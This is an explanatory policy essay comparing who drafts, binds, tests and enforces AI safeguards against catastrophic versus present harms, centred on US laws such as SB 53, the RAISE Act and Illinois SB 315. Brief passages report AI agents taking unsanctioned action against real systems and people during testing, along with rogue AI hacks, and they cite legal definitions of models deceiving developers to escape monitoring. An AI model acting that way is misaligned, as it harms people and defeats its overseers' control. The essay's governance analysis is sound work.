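# Is the Split Between Producers of Catastrophic-Risk and Present-Harm AI Safeguards Peculiar to the United States?

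## What the producer split is and how other countries can test it

The producer split is a division of labour in making safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, the companies that build the most capable AI models wrote most of the early safeguards against catastrophe, such as tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Legislatures, regulators, courts and campaigners produced most of the safeguards against harms that people already suffer, such as biased hiring software and sexual deepfakes. The European Union, China, the United Kingdom and a growing number of other governments now have their own AI rules, so researchers can check whether the same split appears there.

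The answer affects what legislators can do about the split. If American law caused it, countries with other laws can avoid it, and American legislators can undo it. If it comes from something every country shares, such as developers' superior knowledge of their own models, a government that copies a foreign statute will still have the split. The public has a stake too, because a company that writes its own safeguard can also change it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an American advocacy group's blueprint for federal law, describes this freedom to revise commitments "at will" as the basic instability of self-regulation.

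### Safeguards, producers and two kinds of harm

A safeguard is any rule, commitment, test or institution meant to prevent or limit harm from AI, such as a statute or a company's published promise. A developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models, not one that only uses them. A producer is anyone who carries out one of the stages of making a safeguard, so the producers of a rule include both the legislators who voted for it and an attorney general who sues a company for breaking it.

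Catastrophic-risk safeguards address rare, very large-scale harm from AI-aided biological weapons, major cyberattacks, or loss of human control over an AI system. One example is a developer's test of whether its model will help someone make a bioweapon. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

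Present-harm safeguards address harm that is already occurring. For example, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires online platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images once someone notifies them, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, LawAI's primer for state lawmakers. "Present" refers to when the harm occurs, not how severe it is. The primer also describes lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides, and those deaths count as present harm.

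The line between catastrophic-risk and present-harm safeguards is not always clear. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and two developers each published accounts of AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. These events had already happened, yet they resemble the loss of control that catastrophic-risk safeguards exist to prevent. A law aimed at either kind of harm can miss them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI.

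The harm that triggers a safeguard therefore determines its category. A duty that applies only above a catastrophe threshold is a catastrophic-risk safeguard, even if its drafters hoped it would also reduce everyday harms. A safeguard with both kinds of trigger counts once in each category and cannot by itself show whether a country has the split. A duty to report "serious incidents" would count in both if it used the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which covers deaths and the disruption of critical infrastructure as well as violations of human rights and labour law.

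### The four stages of production

Drafting means deciding the wording of a text. Being consulted does not count as drafting because, as ARI puts it, "input is different from authorship". If a company writes a text that a public body can refuse, the company does not count as the sole drafter.

Making a safeguard binding means turning its text into an obligation to someone else, usually by a legislature's vote or a regulator's order. Testing compliance means checking whether conduct matches the text, and this stage belongs to whoever does the checking, with or without legal powers. ARI separates testing compliance from judging adequacy, which means deciding whether the text is good enough. Judging adequacy belongs with drafting, since anyone who can reject a weak text influences its wording. Enforcing means imposing a consequence for a breach. If nobody outside the company holds a stage, it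 goes to the developer by default, because only the developer's choice keeps the safeguard in place.

Lawyers and criminologists distinguished these stages long before general-purpose AI. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that government compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency would approve the rules or send them back, the company's own inspectors would do most of the checking, and the state would punish breaches. He started from the limited reach of public inspection. In 1968 the American securities dealers' association inspected 45 percent of its members, while in 1969 government inspectors reached only 5.5 percent of the dealers outside it. But Braithwaite warned that companies that are more capable of policing themselves are not necessarily more willing to do so. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, similarly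 argue that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI and that regulators should work through the way companies manage their risks.

### A worked example

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a chemistry question. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislators have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training. SB 53 applies above 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, above which it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. A model can therefore carry extra duties in Europe and none under SB 53. Computation is an imperfect measure of capability, because more efficient training may let models trained with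 less computation become equally capable.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023, and other laboratories voluntarily adopted similar approaches. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework.

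Anthropic responded with a second document, a compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, which it describes as largely an evolution of its earlier practice. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The older policy remains in place as a voluntary statement. The two documents need separate entries because their answers differ at two of the four stages. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) provides a further set of answers in recommendations that have not become law.

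| Stage | Anthropic's voluntary policy, from 2023 | Anthropic's framework under SB 53, from 2026 | California's recommendations, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Anthropic | Anthropic, under headings that the legislature chose | The state, through baseline standards |
| Making it binding | Anthropic, by its own promise | Legislature and governor | Legislature and governor, if they act |
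| Testing compliance | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic | Independent verifiers |
| Enforcing | Anthropic | State Attorney General | The state, including emergency shutdown orders |

"Who produced it?" has no single answer in the middle column, because a company writes the framework and a state officer enforces it. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million, when a large developer breaks its own framework. No agency has to approve the framework first, so the arrangement lacks the step that would have given Braithwaite's regulator some control over its quality.

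Testing is the least developed stage. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a version of the bill that required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted text does not require them. State officials receive incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments, and outsiders can read what the companies publish. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its own framework required. Having written the framework, OpenAI was well placed to explain what it meant. It replied that the group had misread the framework, conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had published with the model.

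### Between a promise and a statute

Many safeguards are soft law, meaning official guidance, frameworks and codes that anyone can ignore without penalty. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, caution that a voluntary text may address a problem in more detail than a statute and still create no duty. A public body therefore drafts soft law, but the developer decides whether to be bound by it. A company's own policy is not soft law, because no official body issued it.

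Co-regulation combines a statute with a code or technical standard. The law sets broad duties, and outside experts and industry help draft the detail, as with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the EU's AI Act as a mix of industry-led self-regulation and public enforcement in which companies keep significant discretion over what their obligations mean. Lawfare discusses a similar American proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for a frontier AI regulator modeled on FINRA. FINRA is the industry body that polices American brokers under government supervision, and it succeeded the dealers' association in Braithwaite's figures. Co-regulation is the hardest arrangement to code because several parties write the text. The coding depends on whether a public body could refuse the final version. This rule can understate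 corporate influence because it doesn't record whether a company persuaded the drafters.

### What counts as present, absent or altered

Each country gets eight answers, four for catastrophic-risk safeguards and four for present-harm safeguards, with one for each stage. Where a country has many safeguards of one kind, the answer for a stage is whoever handles that stage for most of them.

- **Present:** developers hold at least three stages for catastrophic-risk safeguards, and public bodies or civil society hold those same stages for present-harm safeguards.
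- **Altered:** that difference survives at only one or two stages, or runs in the opposite direction.
- **Absent:** the same kind of producer holds each stage for both kinds of harm.

Anthropic's 2023 policy differs at all four stages from a present-harm rule produced entirely by public bodies, while its SB 53 framework differs at two, drafting and testing. The split would be classed as present in a country whose only catastrophic-risk safeguard resembled the 2023 policy, and as altered in a country with only the SB 53 arrangement. The cut-off at three stages is a judgement, and a single new power for a regulator can move a country across it, so the stage-by-stage answers deserve more weight than the label.

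Some countries have no safeguards of one kind, and that absence is no evidence for or against the split. Schwab and colleagues usefully record a "confirmed absence" only after a completed search of official sources, which distinguishes a country that has no rule from one that nobody examined. Following Prabhakar and colleagues, a test should also compare each country's whole portfolio, because its best-known law can hide gaps in the rest. Both studies, however, collect official instruments, and Schwab and colleagues exclude voluntary industry commitments on the ground that companies have no mandate to govern. That is sensible for a map of public law, but a test of the producer split has to include company documents, since they are half of what it sets out to explain.

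### Limits of the comparison

There are few cases, and they are not a random sample. Prabhakar and colleagues compare eight jurisdictions and Schwab and colleagues twenty; both chose them deliberately and warn against generalising. A more serious problem is that, by Schwab and colleagues' count, only the United States and China host developers of frontier models. Every other country differs from the United States both in its law and in having no such company to regulate at home, and either difference could explain a different result. China is therefore the most informative comparison, but also one of the harder ones to make. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, leaves China out because its author could not read the country's regulations in Chinese.

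Texts also show little about how regulators and companies behave. A regulator may have a legal power but lack the staff to use it, and a company may treat a voluntary code as binding.

Governments also copy one another's laws. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), says SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide and governments with little regulatory capacity write them into their own law. Five countries that borrowed the same statute are closer to one observation than to five, so a comparison needs to account for the date and origin of each law.

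The same few companies are involved in safeguards nearly everywhere. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that frontier developers set up their own safety policies, took part in drafting the EU's code, and signed voluntary commitments at the White House and at the 2024 summit in Seoul. A framework that appears in London or Brussels may therefore have originated in California. How far safeguards spread this way is disputed. Schwab and colleagues report one view that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, and another that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, which would make them a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign. If the second view is right, people in a country that produced no safeguards may still be protected by one drafted in Europe.

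## Who produced which safeguards in the United States

### The developers' own frameworks

The safety frameworks that have since spread abroad began as voluntary company policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In each, the company sets a threshold for every dangerous capability it tests for and promises tighter security or a restricted release if a model crosses one.

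In May 2024 companies made a joint version of these promises at an AI summit in Seoul. Twenty leading developers have signed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine state, international and company frameworks by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS ranks the Seoul text as one of the two lightest of the nine and thinks it probably came out of negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

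Developers kept the power to rewrite their own policies. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Outside groups could grade the companies but not force them to act. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, gave Anthropic a B– for how well it kept the Seoul promises and gave the other leading laboratories a C or worse. Such graders can more easily check whether a company reported a test than whether the test was good.

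### What California's first bill would have changed

California legislators tried to take over part of this work in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build the means to shut the model down completely. The bill also contained:

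- a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- an annual audit by an outside firm, starting in 2026;
- a duty on operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers meant to train a covered model;
- a Board of Frontier Models to approve state regulations, including updates to the definition of a covered model.

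The developer would still have written its own protocol, but the release ban and a general duty of reasonable care would have set a standard outside its control. The Attorney General could have argued that a model was too dangerous to release even if the developer had fully followed its protocol. No American state has an equivalent in force.

Campaigners concerned with catastrophic risk sponsored SB 1047. A California State Senate press release lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action among its co-sponsors. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost,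 and warned that it could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

SB 1047 shows that some American legislators were willing to regulate frontier models. Both houses of the California legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome.

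### Three state laws built on the frameworks

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and emphasized transparency. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The proposal again came from campaigners. An official analysis by the California Legislature (2025) names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source.

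New York and Illinois then passed laws much like California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats, almost word for word, California's finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copies the same definitions. All three laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations and impose their full duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

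They also share SB 53's definition of catastrophe, with its thresholds of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Legislators lowered the first threshold from more than 100 victims in an earlier version of SB 53 before the California Assembly. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. The model must contribute to the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

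The laws differ mainly in how quickly the state hears about trouble and who checks the company.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
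| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

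The reporting duty is narrower than the table suggests. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the theft of a model or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Deception counts even without an injury if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois adopted the same list. If an AI agent broke into a company's computers and hurt nobody, the incident would therefore usually not have to be reported under any of the three laws.

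Outsiders also can't easily tell which companies the laws cover. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models had passed 10^26 operations as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. But Anthropic also published a compliance framework for SB 53, which suggests that public estimates miss some covered models.

### How New York's law shrank

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It let the Attorney General seek up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An early version required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement when faced with what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Governor Kathy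 Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendment removed the ban on risky releases. It also replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

New York, however, has a new office that can write rules, as the law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, and the developers fund it in proportionate shares. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office to operate a frontier model in the state. The office does not approve frameworks, but with its own staff, income and rule-making power, it could come to influence what they contain. California's emergency office has no comparable role.

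### What Illinois added on outside audits

SB 53 relies on companies to check themselves. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois legislators responded to the same weakness by requiring each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, the first such duty in any American state according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

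The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can insist on security precautions such as a ban on copying. The report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that breaks the framework.

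The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who checks only whether the company has complied. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could do everything its framework promised, an auditor could confirm it, and "it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit itself, arguing that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without any national standard to measure against. Both objections arise because Illinois created an audit without anyone outside the company having written a standard for a safe model.

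### What the federal government has done

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but CSIS notes that most of the state bills adopted its threshold. So although companies invented the framework, a public body first set the threshold that determines which companies must have one.

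Federal testing of AI models now depends on agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, examines models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI assesses what a model can do and what that means for national security. This is different from checking whether a developer has kept the promises in its framework.

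The administration came close to going further. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said that the White House was studying an order requiring developers to prove such models safe before release. The June order instead created a voluntary scheme in which participating companies give the government early access. On 12 June the government also issued a compulsory export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Export control is an inherited mandate, meaning a legal authority that existed before general-purpose AI, so officials could restrict who used a model without a new statute on testing.

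### The fight over state laws

The administration has done little to bind AI developers itself and has tried to stop the states from doing so. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then recommended that agencies steer AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. An executive order in December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override, or pre-empt, them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so whether the state laws survive depends on Congress and the courts.

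State legislators prepared for a federal law in different ways. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it bars the state's cities and counties from adopting new rules on the subject. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule instead of its own only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

A federal law might turn out stricter than the state laws it replaced. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, describes a bill that three senators were negotiating in September 2026. The bill would override state AI laws and create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, who would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal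 court. The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. By mid-September they had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would hold. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

If Congress passed those terms, federal officials could reject a developer's judgement that its model was safe. SB 1047 and New York's original bill would both have let a state Attorney General challenge that judgement in court, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and New York's legislators removed the release ban from their bill.

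### Who produced the safeguards against present harm

Safeguards against present harm have come from a wider range of people, and mostly from people outside the AI companies.

In the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed two California laws protecting performers from AI deepfakes of their likenesses, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* (2024). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had pressed for both laws.

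Senators Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, and teenage girls whose classmates had circulated fake nude images of them campaigned for it. Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes publishing such images a crime and lets the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, act against platforms that fail to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice.

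In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled with the Federal Trade Commission and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. The company's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Reuters journalists had exposed the programme in 2020. The Commission relied on its long-standing power over unfair business practices, so it needed no AI statute.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, helped bring the case. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was liable.

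In all four cases, identifiable people had already been hurt. Victims, journalists and a union could describe the harm without access to a company's models, and existing courts and agencies could often act on their accounts. A campaigner worried about AI-aided bioweapons has no victim to bring to a hearing and usually depends on the developer's own tests for evidence.

The split is less clean than the four examples suggest. Companies sometimes draft present-harm safeguards too. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. Present-harm laws can also leave testing to companies. Colorado's SB 205, an anti-discrimination law of May 2024, required companies using AI for decisions such as hiring to assess their own systems, though in 2025 the legislature postponed its start to June 2026. Self-assessment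 is therefore not confined to catastrophic risk, although it is much more common there.

### What federal documents cover

Four examples are too few to show how much attention government as a whole gives to each kind of harm. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader count, based on 684 federal documents from a public archive. They cover January 2020 to 20 January 2026 and include laws, executive orders, agency documents and bills that never passed. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored each document on 24 risks, where 1 meant no mention, 2 a brief mention and 3 clearly described measures, usually of a paragraph or more. Before choosing that model, the project had compared several models with human reviewers on six documents, a small check for a collection of this size.

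The table includes only the risks most relevant to the split between producers. The two categories of harm are approximate, since cyberattacks, for example, already happen every day.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Of those, documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Closer to catastrophic risk** | | |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 (33%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 (43%) |
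| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 (26%) |
| **Closer to present harm** | | |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 (26%) |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 (39%) |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 (43%) |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 (45%) |

More of these documents address weapons and mass harm than discrimination, and in about as much detail, which suggests that federal bodies did not leave catastrophic risk to the companies. The most common subject is the security of AI systems against attack, which appears in 332 documents, nearly half the total. Loss of control is the one large-scale risk they rarely mention, with 38 mentions in six years.

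The study measures attention, though, not who produces the safeguards. It counts a failed bill as much as a statute, and its scores do not show who wrote a text or who enforces it. The archive also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without naming it, including the kind of authority the Federal Trade Commission used against Rite Aid, so the count probably understates federal activity on present harm. The figures do show that federal officials and legislators have written plenty about catastrophic risk. They have turned much less of it into duties for developers.

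### How far the split holds at home

The split counts as present in the United States from 2023 to 2025. The record fits it closely because developers carried out all four stages for their own frameworks. Executive Order 14110 was a partial exception while it was in force.

The split has counted as altered since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, though developers still do the drafting and most of the testing. If the Illinois audits start on schedule in 2028, outside firms will also take over part of the testing, and drafting will be the only stage that developers clearly control. New York and Illinois borrowed California's text, so the three laws amount to little more than one independent observation.

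Campaigners and state legislatures work on both kinds of safeguard, but they leave more of the content to the companies when the risk is catastrophic. SB 53 gives developers a list of ten headings and lets them decide what to promise under each, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms a deadline in hours.

Developers increasingly ask for binding rules. OpenAI resisted SB 1047 in 2024, but two years later both it and Anthropic supported SB 315, including its audit provisions, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Dougherty reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators that the company would prefer federal action but that matching laws in the three big states could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". Anthropic had already offered legislators its own model transparency law.

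The content of the bills best explains this, though the companies may also have come to accept outside control, as OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models as early as 2023. SB 1047 would have let the state judge whether a model was safe enough to release, while SB 315 holds companies to frameworks they write themselves. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law. Support for SB 315 is good evidence that developers will accept penalties for breaking their own rules. The Senate draft, which includes a power to block a release, would test whether they will also accept rules written by others.

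## The case that American law made the split

On this argument, American law caused the split because Congress passed no general AI statute and created no agency responsible for catastrophe, so developers wrote the catastrophic-risk safeguards themselves. States and courts were active, but they mostly responded to people who had already been hurt. Lawsuits, the usual American remedy, punish harm after it happens, which is too late for a catastrophe. When states did address catastrophic risk, they feared that Congress would override their laws or that judges would strike them down on free-speech grounds, so they required companies to publish their own policies and let the companies decide what those policies contained.

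The scholarly support comes from Robert Kagan, Anu Bradford and David Vogel, who compared regulation in the United States with regulation elsewhere. Their main books predate nearly all the safeguards in question, so anyone making the case has to combine their work with commentary on recent bills. Explaining American inaction is not enough, because whatever caused the split must have affected catastrophic risk and present harm differently.

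### The missing federal statute

*Digital Empires* (Bradford, 2024) describes three ways of governing the digital economy: a market-driven American model, a state-driven Chinese one and a rights-driven European one. In Bradford's account, Americans have traditionally seen government intervention as a threat to both efficient markets and individual liberty. A Congress that shared this view would leave a new technology to the companies that build it.

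Congress has still not passed a general AI law. In a November letter, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly". Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, replied with a plan to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, 2026).

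The lack of a federal statute on catastrophic AI risk cannot explain the split by itself. Congress passed no general law on AI discrimination either, yet companies did not end up writing most of the safeguards against it. The difference lies in older law. The Federal Trade Commission could use its long-standing mandate against Rite Aid, but no agency had a mandate designed for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

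Bradford's model even implies the opposite on one point. She treats national security as the one area where Americans expect the government to step in. Bioweapons and cyberattacks are much closer to national security than biased hiring software is, so her model alone would predict more public control over catastrophic risk than over present harm.

The export controls that the government imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 fit her exception. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls them a de facto licensing regime, improvised from powers not designed for frontier AI and with no due process for the company. Officials could stop a model, but they had no legal standard for judging whether one was safe. That leaves a narrower version of the argument, which is that without a statute the government can intervene in an emergency but has no settled way to take over the routine work of drafting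 and testing.

Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, thinks Bradford exaggerates the contrast between America and Europe. He points to decades of federal support for technology companies, including about $39 billion in manufacturing incentives under a 2022 law on computer chips, and concludes that interests explain American policy better than free-market ideas do. Bradford had already conceded that each model contains parts of the others, but Huq replies that this makes her claim harder to test. If he is right, any government with valuable AI companies at home has a reason to regulate them lightly, whatever its legal tradition.

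Vogel's work raises the question of whether law is the cause. *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), published in The Regulatory Review, summarises his book on health, safety and environmental rules. American rules were generally stricter than Europe's between 1960 and 1990, for example on car emissions and new drugs, but after about 1990 Europe's became stricter. The United States had the same constitutional structure in both periods, so that structure does not by itself prevent precaution.

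Vogel gives three reasons for the change. Public alarm about new risks grew in Europe, regulation became a partisan issue in Washington, and American procedures increasingly required formal risk assessment while Europeans adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a technology whose dangers are still uncertain. Only the third reason is legal. It fits the split well, because there is little evidence for assessing a harm that has never happened. But those procedures bind agencies, and Congress can pass a statute without a risk assessment, so its failure to legislate seems more political than legal.

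Another problem is that the earliest frameworks may show only that companies write documents faster than legislatures do. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 but, as Chun and colleagues recount, did not reach a provisional agreement until December 2023.

### Why courts and states favour visible victims

Kagan calls the American way of making and enforcing policy adversarial legalism, meaning legal contests that the parties and their lawyers control. He contrasts it with the bureaucratic legalism of continental Europe, where judges dominate a more hierarchical process. In *Regulation in a Litigious State*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, he attributes the American style mainly to mistrust of government bureaucracy. Because Congress suspects that officials will not enforce a statute properly, it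 often lets private citizens enforce it by suing. The Regulatory Review's *Kagan the Explorer* (2013) describes this as "government on the cheap", a way to tackle social problems without visibly expanding the state.

Kagan's work gives the best reason to expect American law to treat the two kinds of harm differently. A system that relies on plaintiffs needs an injured person. Megan Garcia could sue Character.AI over her son's death, but nobody can sue over a pandemic that hasn't happened. The lack of a victim matters less where officials routinely inspect products before they are sold.

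*American Adversarialism* (2004), a review essay on Kagan's book, accepts his description but not his explanation. It points out that Canada and Germany are federations too, and that a 2002 survey found only 30 percent of people in France trusted their government. It suggests that Americans may differ mainly in their faith in law and courts. If federalism were enough to cause the split, Canada and Germany should have it as well. The essay also notes that trials ended 11.5 percent of federal civil cases in 1962 and only 1.8 percent in 2001. An active court system can therefore leave developers without a ruling on what the law requires, as it did in Garcia's case.

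Kagan's account of American regulation also fits poorly with how the country handles frontier models. *The Same Only Different*, a set of reflections on his book, describes American business regulation as more punitive than that of other rich countries and less cooperative with companies. But voluntary testing agreements and safety frameworks that companies write for themselves are highly cooperative. A defender of the legal explanation can answer that adversarial regulation needs a regulator or a plaintiff, and catastrophic risk had neither.

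State legislatures fit the argument less well than courts do, because a legislature can act without an injured plaintiff. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws before Congress did and before any catastrophe. Bullock observes that state AI laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. Vogel had seen this in other fields too, as states led by California responded to federal paralysis with rules often modelled on Europe's. Colorado's 2024 anti-discrimination law, which Huq notes is similar to the EU's AI Act, belongs to this tradition. Federalism therefore helped public bodies begin to address catastrophic risk.

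Weak state capacity may explain why developers keep most of the drafting and testing even after a state has made their frameworks binding. Bullock argues that the federal government has far more capacity for complex regulation than any state. Illinois, for instance, gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for its new audits, and the statute refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Because developers pay the auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, though no audit has taken place yet.

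### Lawsuits and harms too large for them

Liability can prevent harm as well as punish it, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them. That incentive weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. No developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic as it could a single family.

Kagan expects accidents and scandals to prompt demands for new regulation, and he ties his optimism about regulation to the certainty that disasters will recur. Regulating in response to accidents works for car crashes and faulty drugs, because society survives each one and can write a better rule afterward. It is a poor way to prepare for losing control of an AI system, which might happen only once.

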